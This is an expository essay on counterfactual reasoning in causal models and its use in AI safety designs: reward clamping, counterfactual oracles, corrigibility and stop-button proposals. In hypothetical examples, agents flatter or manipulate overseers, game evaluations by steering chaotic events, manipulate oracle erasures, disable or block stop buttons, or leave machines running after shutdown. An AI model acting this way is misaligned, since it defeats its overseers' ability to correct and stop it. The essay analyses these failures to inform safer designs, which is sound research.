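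The modeller has the same freedom with quantities measured on a scale. Modellers who add noise to an equation in the usual way assume rank preservation, meaning that a case at the 90th percentile in the actual world is also at the 90th in the counterfactual world. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that one can instead match the percentiles in reverse, 90th with 10th, without changing any observational or experimental result. No data therefore support the additive equation's assumption about the counterfactual world.

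### Whether there is anything to hold fixed

Beckers (2025) uses a more general version of the coin example in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* to examine a long dispute between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl treats noise terms as real conditions that would let us determine the outcome if we knew them, so a single-case counterfactual has a true answer even if nobody can find it. Dawid replies that in many cases no such conditions exist, and that the counterfactual is then meaningless.

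Beckers agrees with Dawid that the conditions may not exist, and argues that this can happen even in a deterministic world. Suppose the most detailed description of a system has three states, 1, 2 and 3, and Y records the state. A coarser variable records only whether the state is 1. If it isn't, Y could be 2 or 3, so Y is random given the coarse variable. Removing the randomness would require another variable that distinguishes 2 from 3. Because a causal model must allow every combination of values, that variable would also need two different values when the state is 1. But state 1 has no further detail for those values to represent.

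Beckers still keeps counterfactuals. If a model already includes every real cause, he treats the outcomes under different values of those causes as independent, which gives the separate coins. "It rained" and "the overseer read the report" are coarse descriptions of this sort, so his view favours a fresh draw for the weather unless the model includes something more detailed that determines it.

The choice of what to hold fixed can affect decisions. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who has to fire one of two guns at their own head. The first gun, the status quo, kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. A utility function based on the principle "first, do no harm" gives switching guns 0.5 if it saves a life and −1 if it causes a death that the first gun would not have caused.

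```
fixed outcomes:    0.5 × 6/42  −  5/42      =  −1/21
random outcomes:   0.5 × (6/7  −  5/6)      =  +1/84
```

The first line assumes that each person has a definite fate with each gun. Switching then saves a life with probability 6/42 and ends one with probability 5/42, yet the utility function ranks it below not switching, which is absurd. The second line treats each outcome as a matter of chance and compares the two survival probabilities, so switching ranks higher.

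Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe a case where outcomes aren't random. One snakebite antidote fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and another fails for the 1/7 with a different condition. The numbers are the same as before, but the switch would kill particular people, so the first calculation makes sense. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) adds a case from criminal justice, where 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest after release and 6/7 would avoid it under cash bail. Preferring release no longer looks absurd in this case, because imposing bail has its own downsides.

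An overseer's temperament is like the genetic condition, since the same person would have it in either world. The weather on the review day is more like the spin of the cylinder.

### Replaying a language model's randomness

An agent built on a language model has one source of noise that a designer can actually record. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability p_i for every possible token and draws one at random. The Gumbel-max trick is a way to make this draw:

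```
next token  =  the i with the largest value of  log p_i + g_i
```

Each g_i is an independent random number from a standard Gumbel distribution. The tokens come out with the right probabilities, and all the randomness is in the g_i. To find out what the model would have written after a different prompt, we can store the g_i, change the prompt, compute the new log probabilities and add the stored g_i to them.

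*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this procedure. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) starts from an existing text, infers noise that could have produced it, and reuses that noise after a change to the model. Inferring the noise corresponds to the abduction step in Pearl's procedure. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to generate versions of a student's writing under changed conditions.

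Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no", gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and happens to write "yes". We then change the prompt and compare replaying the same noise with running the model again with fresh noise.

| Probability of "yes" after the new prompt | Chance of "yes" with the old noise | Chance of "yes" in a new run |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% |

With the old noise, a run that gave "yes" still gives "yes" whenever the new prompt makes "yes" more likely relative to "no". This property is called counterfactual stability. Under the second prompt, half of the 60% of runs that originally gave "yes" keep it, and none of the runs that gave "no" change to "yes", so the overall rate of "yes" is 30%, the same as with new noise.

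Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a new run is the better general answer and that stability is an added bias towards the original text. If 1,000 outputs are equally likely under both prompts, stability requires the counterfactual output to be the same as the actual one, although nothing about the new prompt favours it. The Gumbel method also does more than enforce stability. In one example with three tokens, the new prompt gives them probabilities of 40%, 0% and 60%, and the replay changes these to 35%, 0% and 65%. Beckers finds nothing in the observed output to justify the shift.

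He also considers keeping the computer's actual random numbers, which can depend on details such as the time of day. The answer to "what would the model have written after another prompt?" could then change completely if we add "and on Wednesday instead of Tuesday". This is the September weather problem on a small scale. The computer has a definite internal state that we could hold fixed, but few people who ask about the prompt care about that state.

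The bias can still be useful. Beckers notes that replayed noise lets researchers compare language models with fewer samples, because less of the difference between two outputs is due to luck. Replayed noise is less suitable for finding which small change to a prompt would have altered the output, because it makes such changes look rarer.

Researchers who study a model's written reasoning usually rerun the later steps after changing a sentence. For each sentence, *Thought Anchors* (2025) generates 100 continuations with the original sentence and 100 with a newly generated replacement, then compares the distributions of final answers. Its measure of importance uses only replacements that differ in meaning, because a paraphrase would tell us little. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that the content of a removed sentence often comes back later in the reasoning, so it adds a measure that uses only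 continuations where the content never reappears. The first measure estimates the effect of replacing a sentence, while the second estimates the effect of keeping its content out of the rest of the reasoning.

A single new run mixes the effect of the change with sampling noise. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step in an agent based on OpenAI's older model GPT-4o and let it regenerate the rest. The final answer stayed nearly the same in 96% of the science cases but only 20% of the mathematics cases. Noise is unlikely to explain the science result, because it would tend to make answers differ. But in mathematics, some answers might have changed even if the first step had been left alone. Repeated runs with and without the change, as in *Thought Anchors*, would separate the two effects.

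### How fast a difference grows

In a language model the designer can choose whether to replay the noise. The weather offers no such choice, and even complete knowledge of its laws would not be enough to compute the other world for long. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed why in 1963 with a very simplified model of moving air. In its standard form, it has three variables and no randomness:

```
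dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z
```

Two copies of this system that start close together move apart, on average, at an exponential rate of about 0.9 per unit of time. A difference of size d at the start becomes roughly d · e^(0.9t) after time t. If the copies initially differ by one part in a billion, the difference grows as follows:

| Time | Approximate difference |
|---|---|
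| 0 | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 0.000008 |
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 23 | 1 |

After about 23 time units, the difference is large enough to matter for the system as a whole, and soon afterwards the state of one copy is almost no help in predicting the state of the other. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 7.7 time units.

Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested what this does to Pearl's three steps. They simulated two chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler systems, and logistic growth, in which a population rises towards a stable level. Each simulation included random disturbances and measurement errors. They estimated the hidden states, the equations' parameters and the disturbances from the noisy measurements. They then shifted the starting point of the chaotic systems by 0.0001 and recomputed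 the path with the inferred disturbances.

They did this with the true parameters, with their best estimates, and with values drawn at random from the plausible range. In the Lorenz system, the recomputed paths departed from the reference path after about 500, 300 and 10 steps respectively. In the logistic growth model, the paths stayed fairly close to the reference even though the starting value had changed from 10 to 20, because the system settles down by about step 1,000.

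The estimates of what had actually happened remained accurate throughout, even though the counterfactual was wrong. A designer who can check a model only against actual history would therefore miss the error.

The figure of 500 steps needs some care because Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference path without random disturbances. That path isn't the one that would have followed from the new starting point with the actual noise, so part of the gap would have appeared even if they had inferred the noise perfectly. Comparing the three sets of parameters is more informative, since they all share this reference.

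The conditions were also favourable because the researchers knew the form of the equations. An agent that learns its own simulator from data has to infer the hidden state as well. *World Models* (2026), a survey of such simulators, notes that several hidden states can often explain the same observations.

### One history and its probabilities

Saying that a butterfly's flap caused a tornado a month later seems to give the butterfly some power over tornadoes. Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, argues that the flap can make a difference to whether this tornado occurs while making no difference to the probability of a tornado. His argument assumes deterministic physics and goes as follows:

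1. "The butterfly flaps" describes a huge number of slightly different exact movements, and so does "the butterfly doesn't flap". Hold the rest of the world at its exact actual state.
2. Some of the exact movements in each group lead to a tornado and the others don't. After enough time, the two sorts are so finely intermixed that neighbouring movements often lead to different outcomes.
3. The share that leads to a tornado is almost the same in both groups, and close to the general frequency of tornadoes. Park compares this to a drop of ink in a glass of water, which ends up spread evenly wherever it went in.

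A flap therefore leaves the chance of a tornado unchanged. But suppose tornadoes occur at this place on 1% of days, and one did occur. If the butterfly hadn't flapped, the chance of a tornado would have been about 1%, so there would probably have been none. Park describes changing an event in the distant past as re-rolling the dice for the present.

Philosophical theories of causation disagree about whether such a flap is a cause. Park attributes this to vagueness in the ordinary idea of causation. A designer doesn't have to settle the disagreement, but the argument clarifies what it means to leave out the arrow from report to storm. Leaving it out is almost exactly right as a claim about how likely storms are, though probably wrong as a claim about one particular September.

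Park's first step also keeps the exact background fixed, so only events that the change could have reached by the time in question should be redrawn. If the background were held fixed only roughly, say at the same temperature and pressure, even a storm on a distant planet would "probably not have happened" without the butterfly's flap, simply because storms are rare. No butterfly on Earth could have affected that storm.

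### What a long horizon does to a reward

Suppose a designer pays an agent the difference between a project's actual profit and the profit it would have made if nobody had read the agent's report. The report adds 1 to the profit. Weather and similar events add a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, and by the time the project ends, the amount in the actual world is unrelated to the amount in the counterfactual world.

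If the model holds the weather fixed, the random amounts cancel and the agent receives exactly 1. If the model draws the weather again, the payment still averages 1, but its standard deviation is √200, or about 14. Assuming a normal distribution, the agent would then lose money about 47% of the time. One such payment is a poor measure of this particular report because it mostly reflects the weather.

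Both methods give the same average, so a designer who needs only the average can hold the weather fixed for convenience, just as researchers can replay noise to compare language models with fewer samples. With a fresh draw of the weather, the designer would need about 800 cases to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.5.

A penalty for side effects is more vulnerable because distances don't cancel in this way. Suppose the penalty measures how far the September weather is from what it would have been under a baseline action. Almost every other action, including typing the same report more slowly, then incurs a similar penalty, so the penalty can't separate careful actions from careless ones.

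Averages are also less safe in a hybrid world. Suppose the reward is 1 if an outdoor launch succeeds and the overseer approves of the agent. Both require a dry day, and half of all days are dry. The launch follows the actual report, while the designer holds the overseer's opinion fixed at the value it would have under a plain report.

| Weather in the two worlds | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 |
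| Unrelated | 0.25 |
| Always opposite | 0 |

The average depends on how the two worlds are related, as it does with the players who learn to block, but here the designer would never have thought to include the shared factor. The problem again disappears if the score is a sum of terms that each depend on only one world.

### Averaging, coarser variables and shorter horizons

Averaging over all the noise removes some that is specific to the case and should stay. In the report model, it would lose the 3 points of goodwill that one overseer had before reading the flattering report. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest a mixed approach for a similar medical case, where some patients have migraines that never respond to a drug and other patients respond with some probability. Their approach holds fixed whether someone has migraines across the two worlds, but not the chance response.

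We can do the same for the overseer by splitting the 3 points into a lasting temperament and a passing mood. Suppose both are normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 4 for temperament and 1 for mood. The best estimate of the temperament is then

```
3 × 4 / (4 + 1)  =  2.4
```

If we keep the temperament and redraw the mood, the expected opinion after a plain report is 2.4, compared with 3 if we hold all the noise fixed and 0 if we redraw everything. The designer has to supply the two variances. Repeated observations of the same overseer could help estimate them, provided moods on different days are unrelated.

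Another option is to use coarser variables, such as average sales over a year instead of sales on a given day. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, connects the long-run equilibria of processes that change over time, and the way interventions shift them, with structural causal models. The causal model then works as a compressed description of the whole process. For example, suppose an opinion O develops by the rule

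```
next O  =  0.5 · O  +  c  +  noise
```

A one-point difference in the starting opinion shrinks to about 0.001 after ten steps. If an intervention permanently raises c by one point, the long-run average of O rises by two points. Small accidental differences therefore fade, while the lasting influence that the designer wants to measure remains.

This works only for quantities that return to a stable level. Which party governs a country is a coarse variable, but a storm on polling day might decide a close election, and the consequences could last for years. A coarser variable can also bring back the noise problem. As Beckers's three-state example shows, a coarse description may have no further facts that determine the outcome, so there may be nothing to hold fixed.

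The simplest remedy is to score the agent soon after it acts, before small differences have time to grow. How soon depends on the system. In the Lorenz system, a designer who can tolerate a difference of 0.07 has about 20 time units if the two worlds start a billionth apart, but only about 7 if they start a ten-thousandth apart. Nobody has measured a comparable growth rate for office politics or public opinion. Scoring early also misses the slow effects that often matter most, such as an overseer coming to rely on the agent over several months.

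### Choosing the accident

The discussion so far treats chaotic events as accidents, but a sufficiently capable agent might be able to choose among them. Park's result assumes that the butterfly's exact movement isn't finely tailored to the outcome. If someone computed which movements lead to a tornado and had the butterfly make one of them, a tornado would be highly probable.

The weather example shows how much an agent could gain in an evaluation that follows every detail. Suppose the agent can word its report in 1,000 equally good ways, and a perfect simulator shows that each wording leads to different, unrelated September weather. The weather adds a random amount to the profit, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 1,000 such draws averages about 32 points above the mean, so an agent that picks the wording with the highest simulated profit would gain about that much from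 the weather and 1 point from the report's content.

Averaging over the weather gives all 1,000 wordings the same score and removes this reward, but it also prevents the evaluation from detecting steering. If the agent could bring about particular storms, a designer who had classed storms as noise would count their effects as luck. Leaving chaotic variables out of a side-effect penalty creates a similar gap, because the agent could have a large influence through those variables without being penalized.

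Steering a chaotic system far in advance is hard for the same reason that forecasting it is. To choose the state of the Lorenz system 23 time units ahead, an agent would have to know the present state to about one part in a billion, and for 46 units, to about one part in a billion billion. It would also have to know about every other disturbance along the way, including other people opening and closing doors. But an agent that can act repeatedly doesn't have to plan the whole path in advance. It can make a small correction, observe the result and correct again, so each forecast only has to be accurate until the next correction. Sensitivity to small changes then helps the agent, because even a weak push can have a large effect.

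## How a capable agent acts on a counterfactual evaluation

Once the designer has settled which variables to clamp, at which values, and what happens to the weather, every action has a definite score. A capable agent will find the highest-scoring action, but it then has to carry it out in a world where no variables are clamped.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a family of designs around this gap. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.) The agent finds the best action in a planning world, a model that its designers deliberately made different from reality, and then performs that action in the real world. Holtman uses the planning world to specify the agent, not to describe reality, so the agent can know that the two worlds differ. One of the paper's imaginary worlds has a red die with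 a six on every side. Suppose a ticket is worth 1 if the red die and an ordinary green die total at least 7. An agent that planned in that world would pay almost 1 for the ticket, because it always wins there. With two ordinary dice, the ticket has only a 21 in 36 chance of winning.

In another of his examples, a recommender lines up five posts. At each step, the user clicks through to the next post or leaves the site. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on the first panda post with probability 0.4. But reading about pandas changes the user's opinion of them, and from then on the user clicks on every panda post.

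| Posts | Expected clicks with the opinion clamped | Expected clicks in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 0.66 | 2.00 |

An ordinary agent shows the pandas, while the clamped agent shows the cats. In the clamped agent's planning world, the first panda post doesn't make the later ones more attractive, so the agent has no reason to show pandas to change the user's opinion.

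The agent may still change the user's opinion. If the user clicked on a first panda post with probability 0.55, the panda sequence would score highest in the planning world, at 1.16, and the agent would choose it. The user's opinion would then change just as it would under the ordinary agent. The agent will also change the user's opinion if every available post does so in some way, since it has to show something.

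### When undirected influence is harmless

Removing an incentive therefore makes people safer only if the influence that remains does little damage. This is Farquhar and colleagues' stability condition, which they compare to the difference between safety and security in computing. A program that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their work protects them against accidents, but not against someone who wants to delete it. A secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that can survive accidents but not deliberate attacks.

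One example is enough to show that a system is unstable, as the drift in the recommendation experiment did, but stability is harder to establish. If someone could deliberately harm a state, some behaviours harm it, so the designer can't show that all behaviours are harmless. Instead, the designer has to show that the agent is unlikely to arrive at a harmful one while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as an empirical question and a matter of degree.

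Testing randomly chosen behaviours gives limited assurance because the agent doesn't choose at random. If 300 such behaviours do no harm, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all behaviours are harmful. But if one behaviour in a thousand is harmful and it also scores highest on the permitted objective, the agent will choose it every time. A more capable agent also considers more behaviours, so a state that was stable around a weak agent may not be stable around a stronger one.

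Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for parts that designers can isolate, such as the machinery that implements a reward function, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The second case seems weaker, because people developed their resistance to pressure from other people, not from a very capable agent.

### Taking no care

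An agent that ignores its influence on the overseer also has no reason to limit that influence. *stop buttons and causal graphs* gives the example of an AI that is indifferent to its stop button. The AI won't make a serious effort to press it, but if someone leaves the button on the floor, the AI won't avoid standing on it.

The report-writing agent can fail in the same way. Suppose it has a third option, a rude report with a quality of 3.1 that lowers the overseer's opinion to −5. Under the ordinary reward, the rude report scores −1.9, so the agent would never send it. With the opinion clamped at 0, it scores 3.1, which is higher than the plain report's 3. The clamp removes the agent's reason to be polite as well as its reason to flatter the overseer.

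The agent may also ignore warnings. The AI with the button on the floor ignores a hand moving towards the button and reacts only once somebody has pressed it. A comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a related case, where the agent sees a coin flip that affects whether a human will press the button. The evaluation uses a separate, imagined flip, and the actual flip gives no information about it. The agent therefore carries on making paperclips when people might prefer it to start winding down.

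The designer could add a penalty for rudeness or for touching the button, but such penalties work only for harms someone can list in advance.

### Errors about worlds that never occur

The agent's planning world is usually a learned model with errors, and the more actions the agent searches, the more likely it is to choose one whose value the model greatly overestimates. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 actions that are all worth 0 in a hybrid world, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will seem to be worth about 3.2. With a million actions, it will seem to be worth about 4.9.

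Ordinary agents also overrate actions, but they correct the error by trying the action, seeing what it is worth and updating the model. Nobody observes the hybrid world, so an agent that evaluates actions there could go on choosing the same overrated action indefinitely.

The designer could make the imagined condition actually occur from time to time, as erasure events do for oracles. Where this is impossible, the designer could score each action at the lowest value consistent with the data. The agent would then gain nothing from an optimistic error, but it would also avoid many good actions whose value is uncertain.

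*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* describes a different kind of error, using the example of an agent that orders food for a meetup. (Corrigibility means, roughly, that an agent accepts correction and doesn't manipulate the people who give it.) In each training episode, a random draw picks a dish. People then ask for that dish, whatever the agent does, and the agent is rewarded if they get it. The agent learns to listen to people because their requests are its only evidence about the draw. It has no reason to manipulate them, because it can't change what they ask for in training.

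Real people react to the agent, so they may object to a dish just after the agent suggests it. The agent could take one such objection for a coincidence, but several are good evidence that its own suggestions are causing them. The objections then give it no information about a hidden draw, and its training gave it no other reason to respect them.

Training does little to prevent this. If a request looks like a reaction by chance one time in ten, five in a row will look like reactions in only one of every 100,000 episodes, so an agent that ignored people in those episodes would lose almost no reward. The post concludes that the possibilities in an evaluation should have the same statistical properties as what actually happens. But human behaviour is realistic only if it responds to the agent, and the design was supposed to remove that response. The post offers no remedy that works on a larger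 scale.

### The random draw, the scorer and later episodes

The counterfactual oracle design relies on the oracle being unable to influence whether its answer is erased. The oracle's expected reward is P(E) · E[S | E], where E is the erasure and S the score. If it could change P(E), it would gain by making erasures more common when it expects a positive score and rarer when it expects a negative one. If the score is the negative squared error, it is never positive. With an expected squared error of 4 and an erasure probability of 1%, the expected reward is −0.04, and preventing erasures would raise it to 0.

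Adding 4 to the score would remove this incentive for that question, but harder and easier questions would need different constants. The developers could instead skip the learning step whenever there is no erasure, so that training never compares erased episodes with the rest. But an oracle that can influence the draw could still improve its average by making erasures fall on easy questions. It is better to protect the draw itself, for example by using a physical source of randomness that has no connection to the oracle.

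The scoring system needs similar protection because it must still receive the answer, even when an erasure keeps human readers from seeing it. A scorer that only subtracts one number from another is much harder to influence than one that has to interpret text. It is also the kind of isolated component that is most plausibly stable.

Both protections assume that the oracle cares only about the current episode. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats this as a separate property from predicting a counterfactual, and an oracle can have one without the other. Suppose a misleading answer costs 4 points of accuracy if it is erased, which happens 1% of the time. If people read it, they change their plans in a way that makes the next 100 quarters easier to predict, and each later score rises by 1 point if that quarter has an erasure. For an oracle that adds up its rewards over all episodes, the comparison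 is

```
expected cost now:     0.01 × 4               =  0.04
expected gain later:   0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × 1  =  0.99
```

The oracle would give the misleading answer. If it cared only about the current episode, it would count the loss from that answer but not the gain in later episodes. Developers can limit the reward to the current episode, but, as Dai warned, the trained system may still care about later ones.

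One could imagine a world in which all later answers go unread too. This removes the gain, but 100 erasures in a row will never happen by chance, so the oracle would have to rely on its model. The imagined users would also have spent 25 years asking questions and getting no answers, so they might behave oddly.

### Changing one action or the whole policy

So far the agent's choice has been independent of everything it doesn't cause, but that isn't true when the clamped value comes from the agent's own policy, as in decoupled approval. In the report model, let q be the probability that the agent flatters. We score each report by its own quality plus the opinion that would follow a second report drawn independently from the same policy. That opinion averages 2q.

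If we intervene on a single action, q stays the same. The plain report scores 3 + 2q and the flattering one scores 2 + 2q, so the agent should write plainly. If we intervene on the policy, both draws change, and the average score is

```
3 − q + 2q  =  3 + q
```

This is highest when the agent always flatters. The same scoring formula recommends opposite behaviour, depending on what we change.

Both kinds of intervention can happen during development. A training rule in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* uses the policy twice, once as the thing to improve and once as a constant, which corresponds to changing single actions. But if the developers train several agents and keep the one with the highest average score, they are comparing policies, and the flatterer scores higher, 4 to 3. A default from outside the agent avoids this conflict. If the opinion always comes from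 a plain report, the average score is 3 − q, and both interventions favour writing plainly. Farquhar and colleagues also advise against a clamp that depends on the current policy, because the usual proofs that training converges no longer apply.

Decision theorists know this ambiguity from Newcomb's problem, which Sjölander analyses with structural equations. An agent receives one box and may also take a second, which contains a small sum x. An accurate predictor has already put a large sum z in the first box if it expected the agent not to take the second. If we intervene on the act, the contents of the boxes stay the same, so taking both earns x more than taking only the first.

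Sjölander adds a variable for the decision theory that the agent follows and intervenes on that. This can change the prediction too, if the predictor picks up signs of how the agent reasons. Let Δ be the amount by which a theory that recommends both boxes, compared with one that recommends leaving the second, raises the chance that the predictor expects the agent to take both. The theory that recommends both boxes does better only if

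```
Δ  <  x / z
```

With x = 1,000 and z = 1,000,000, an effect of more than 0.1 percentage points reverses the ranking. If the predictor relies only on things like age and education, which the theory doesn't affect, Δ is 0 and taking both boxes is better.

Copies of an AI system can play the same role as the predictor. Suppose each copy could give an answer that lowers its own reward by x and raises a later copy's reward by z. Intervening on one answer doesn't change earlier copies' answers, so a copy that cares only about its own episode counts only the loss of x. But if the intervention is on the shared policy, the earlier answers change too, and each copy after the first gains z − x. Influence across episodes can therefore return even though each copy cares only about its own.

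The designer can respond by requiring the agent to evaluate single actions, with all other copies held fixed. The designer is then constraining the agent's reasoning as well as its reward, and a diagram with only one decision node doesn't show whether the agent reasons as required.

### Counterfactual stop buttons

A stop button puts these questions in a compact form. People should be able to stop the agent, and the agent should have no reason to prevent them or to provoke them into it. *Stop button* proposes a utility that adds up two counterfactuals:

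```
utility  =  B_s + V_f
```

B is 1 if someone presses the button and the agent shuts down, and V is whatever the agent would otherwise pursue. The subscript s means that we intervene to make a human try to press the button, and f means that we intervene so that no human tries. If V is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, the agent's main options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | B_s | V_f | Utility |
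|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button working | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Disables the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Persuading people not to press gains nothing, because both terms already fix whether they try. Frightening them into pressing gains nothing either.

The post lists several drawbacks. The agent has a reason to watch people closely for any sign that they want to press the button. The threat of being stopped gives it no reason to please them, so V has to include everything they care about. The agent also has no incentive to stop its other projects when it shuts down. If it has already sent out machines to carry on its work, it can shut down, receive the full value of B_s and leave the machines running.

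This last drawback arises because the default rule leaves in place everything the agent did before the button press. Whether that helps depends on what B measures.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in the comments that the agent might treat a real wish to stop it differently from an imagined one. For example, people might see what the agent is doing and want to shut it down after it has already blocked their access. The agent cares only about a wish created by an intervention, but this wish has ordinary causes. The author replied that the agent's earlier preparations count against it, because the evaluation runs the agent's actual policy, including everything it has built, and only then makes people try to press the button. If they can't reach the button, B_s is 0. By the consistency property, when people really are trying to press it, B_s equals what actually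 happens.

An obstacle to the button lowers the score because it remains in place, and an independent machine is not captured by the score for the same reason. Extending B to cover everything the agent has set in motion would fix this, but someone would have to define "everything". The post suggests adding a measure of the agent's impact but does not develop one.

Soares also argued that a capable agent would notice that real people react to it, unlike the people in its training. The author came to accept this for tasks like ordering food, but not necessarily for the stop button, because the agent should shut down at the first sign that someone wants it to, before it has seen much evidence of people's reactions.

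### Two assumptions about one button

Wentworth and Lorell deal with earlier preparations more directly in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. Their agent acts once before people decide whether to press the button and once afterwards. It contains two subagents, and if they can't agree on an action, the agent takes a default one. One subagent pursues the ordinary task under do(button not pressed), and the other pursues shutdown under do(button pressed).

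Each subagent is willing to give up control in the case it treats as impossible, so they agree that the first will take over if nobody presses the button and the second will if somebody does. Before that, each can veto anything that is worse for it than the default. Suppose the default is worth 0 to both. A helper that nobody can stop is worth 10 to the first subagent and −5 to the second, so the second vetoes it. A helper that obeys the button is worth 9 to the first and 1 to the second, so both accept it.

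The proposal has to intervene on the button, because conditioning on it would bring the manipulation back. A comment gives an example with three equally likely cases. In one, somebody presses the button, and in another, nobody does. Both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second. The subagents have to agree in advance what the AI will do with that control.

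| What the AI does if it controls the button | First subagent, given "not pressed" | Second subagent, given "pressed" | First subagent, do(not pressed) | Second subagent, do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses it | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leaves it alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With conditioning, both subagents prefer to leave the button alone, because doing so adds a good case to the first subagent's average and removes a bad one from the second's. With interventions, the choice makes no difference to either. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) examines a version based on bargaining, and Wentworth replies that the main thing missing from it is the interventions, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

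The subagents also act on assumptions that can cost them money. Jessica Taylor notes that the agent would bet that the button is independent of the person pressing it, and would lose to anyone who knows it isn't, much like the buyer of the dice ticket. In the discussion of the proposal, Wentworth concedes that Newcomb-style problems are likely to cause trouble. If another system simulates the agent, the simulation also contains a button, so he suggests intervening on every simulated copy of it.

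The veto has problems of its own. If the shutdown subagent most prefers doing nothing, it will veto everything else. Elliott Thornley adds that this subagent might block an investment that pays off only if the agent keeps running, though Wentworth replies that this depends on how the subagent's utility counts the cost. And neither subagent has a reason to keep the button working or its operators alive.

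Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare such designs with older ones that pay the agent a compensating reward when people shut it down. Intervening on the instruction does better, because the agent then has a reason to prepare for every instruction and to avoid creating successors that won't obey. But it still has no reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt therefore set out three conditions on the agent's behaviour:

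- The agent is obedient, meaning that it is certain to shut down if we intervene to make the human request it.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. In all other cases, the outcome is at least as good as shutting down. The average is therefore no lower than the value of always shutting down, which is at least 0 because the agent is cautious. Without caution, the agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human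 would never switch it off.

Vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human, so a designer who wants to train for them has to estimate the kind of value that clamping was meant to avoid estimating. The conditions also allow some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to stop it.
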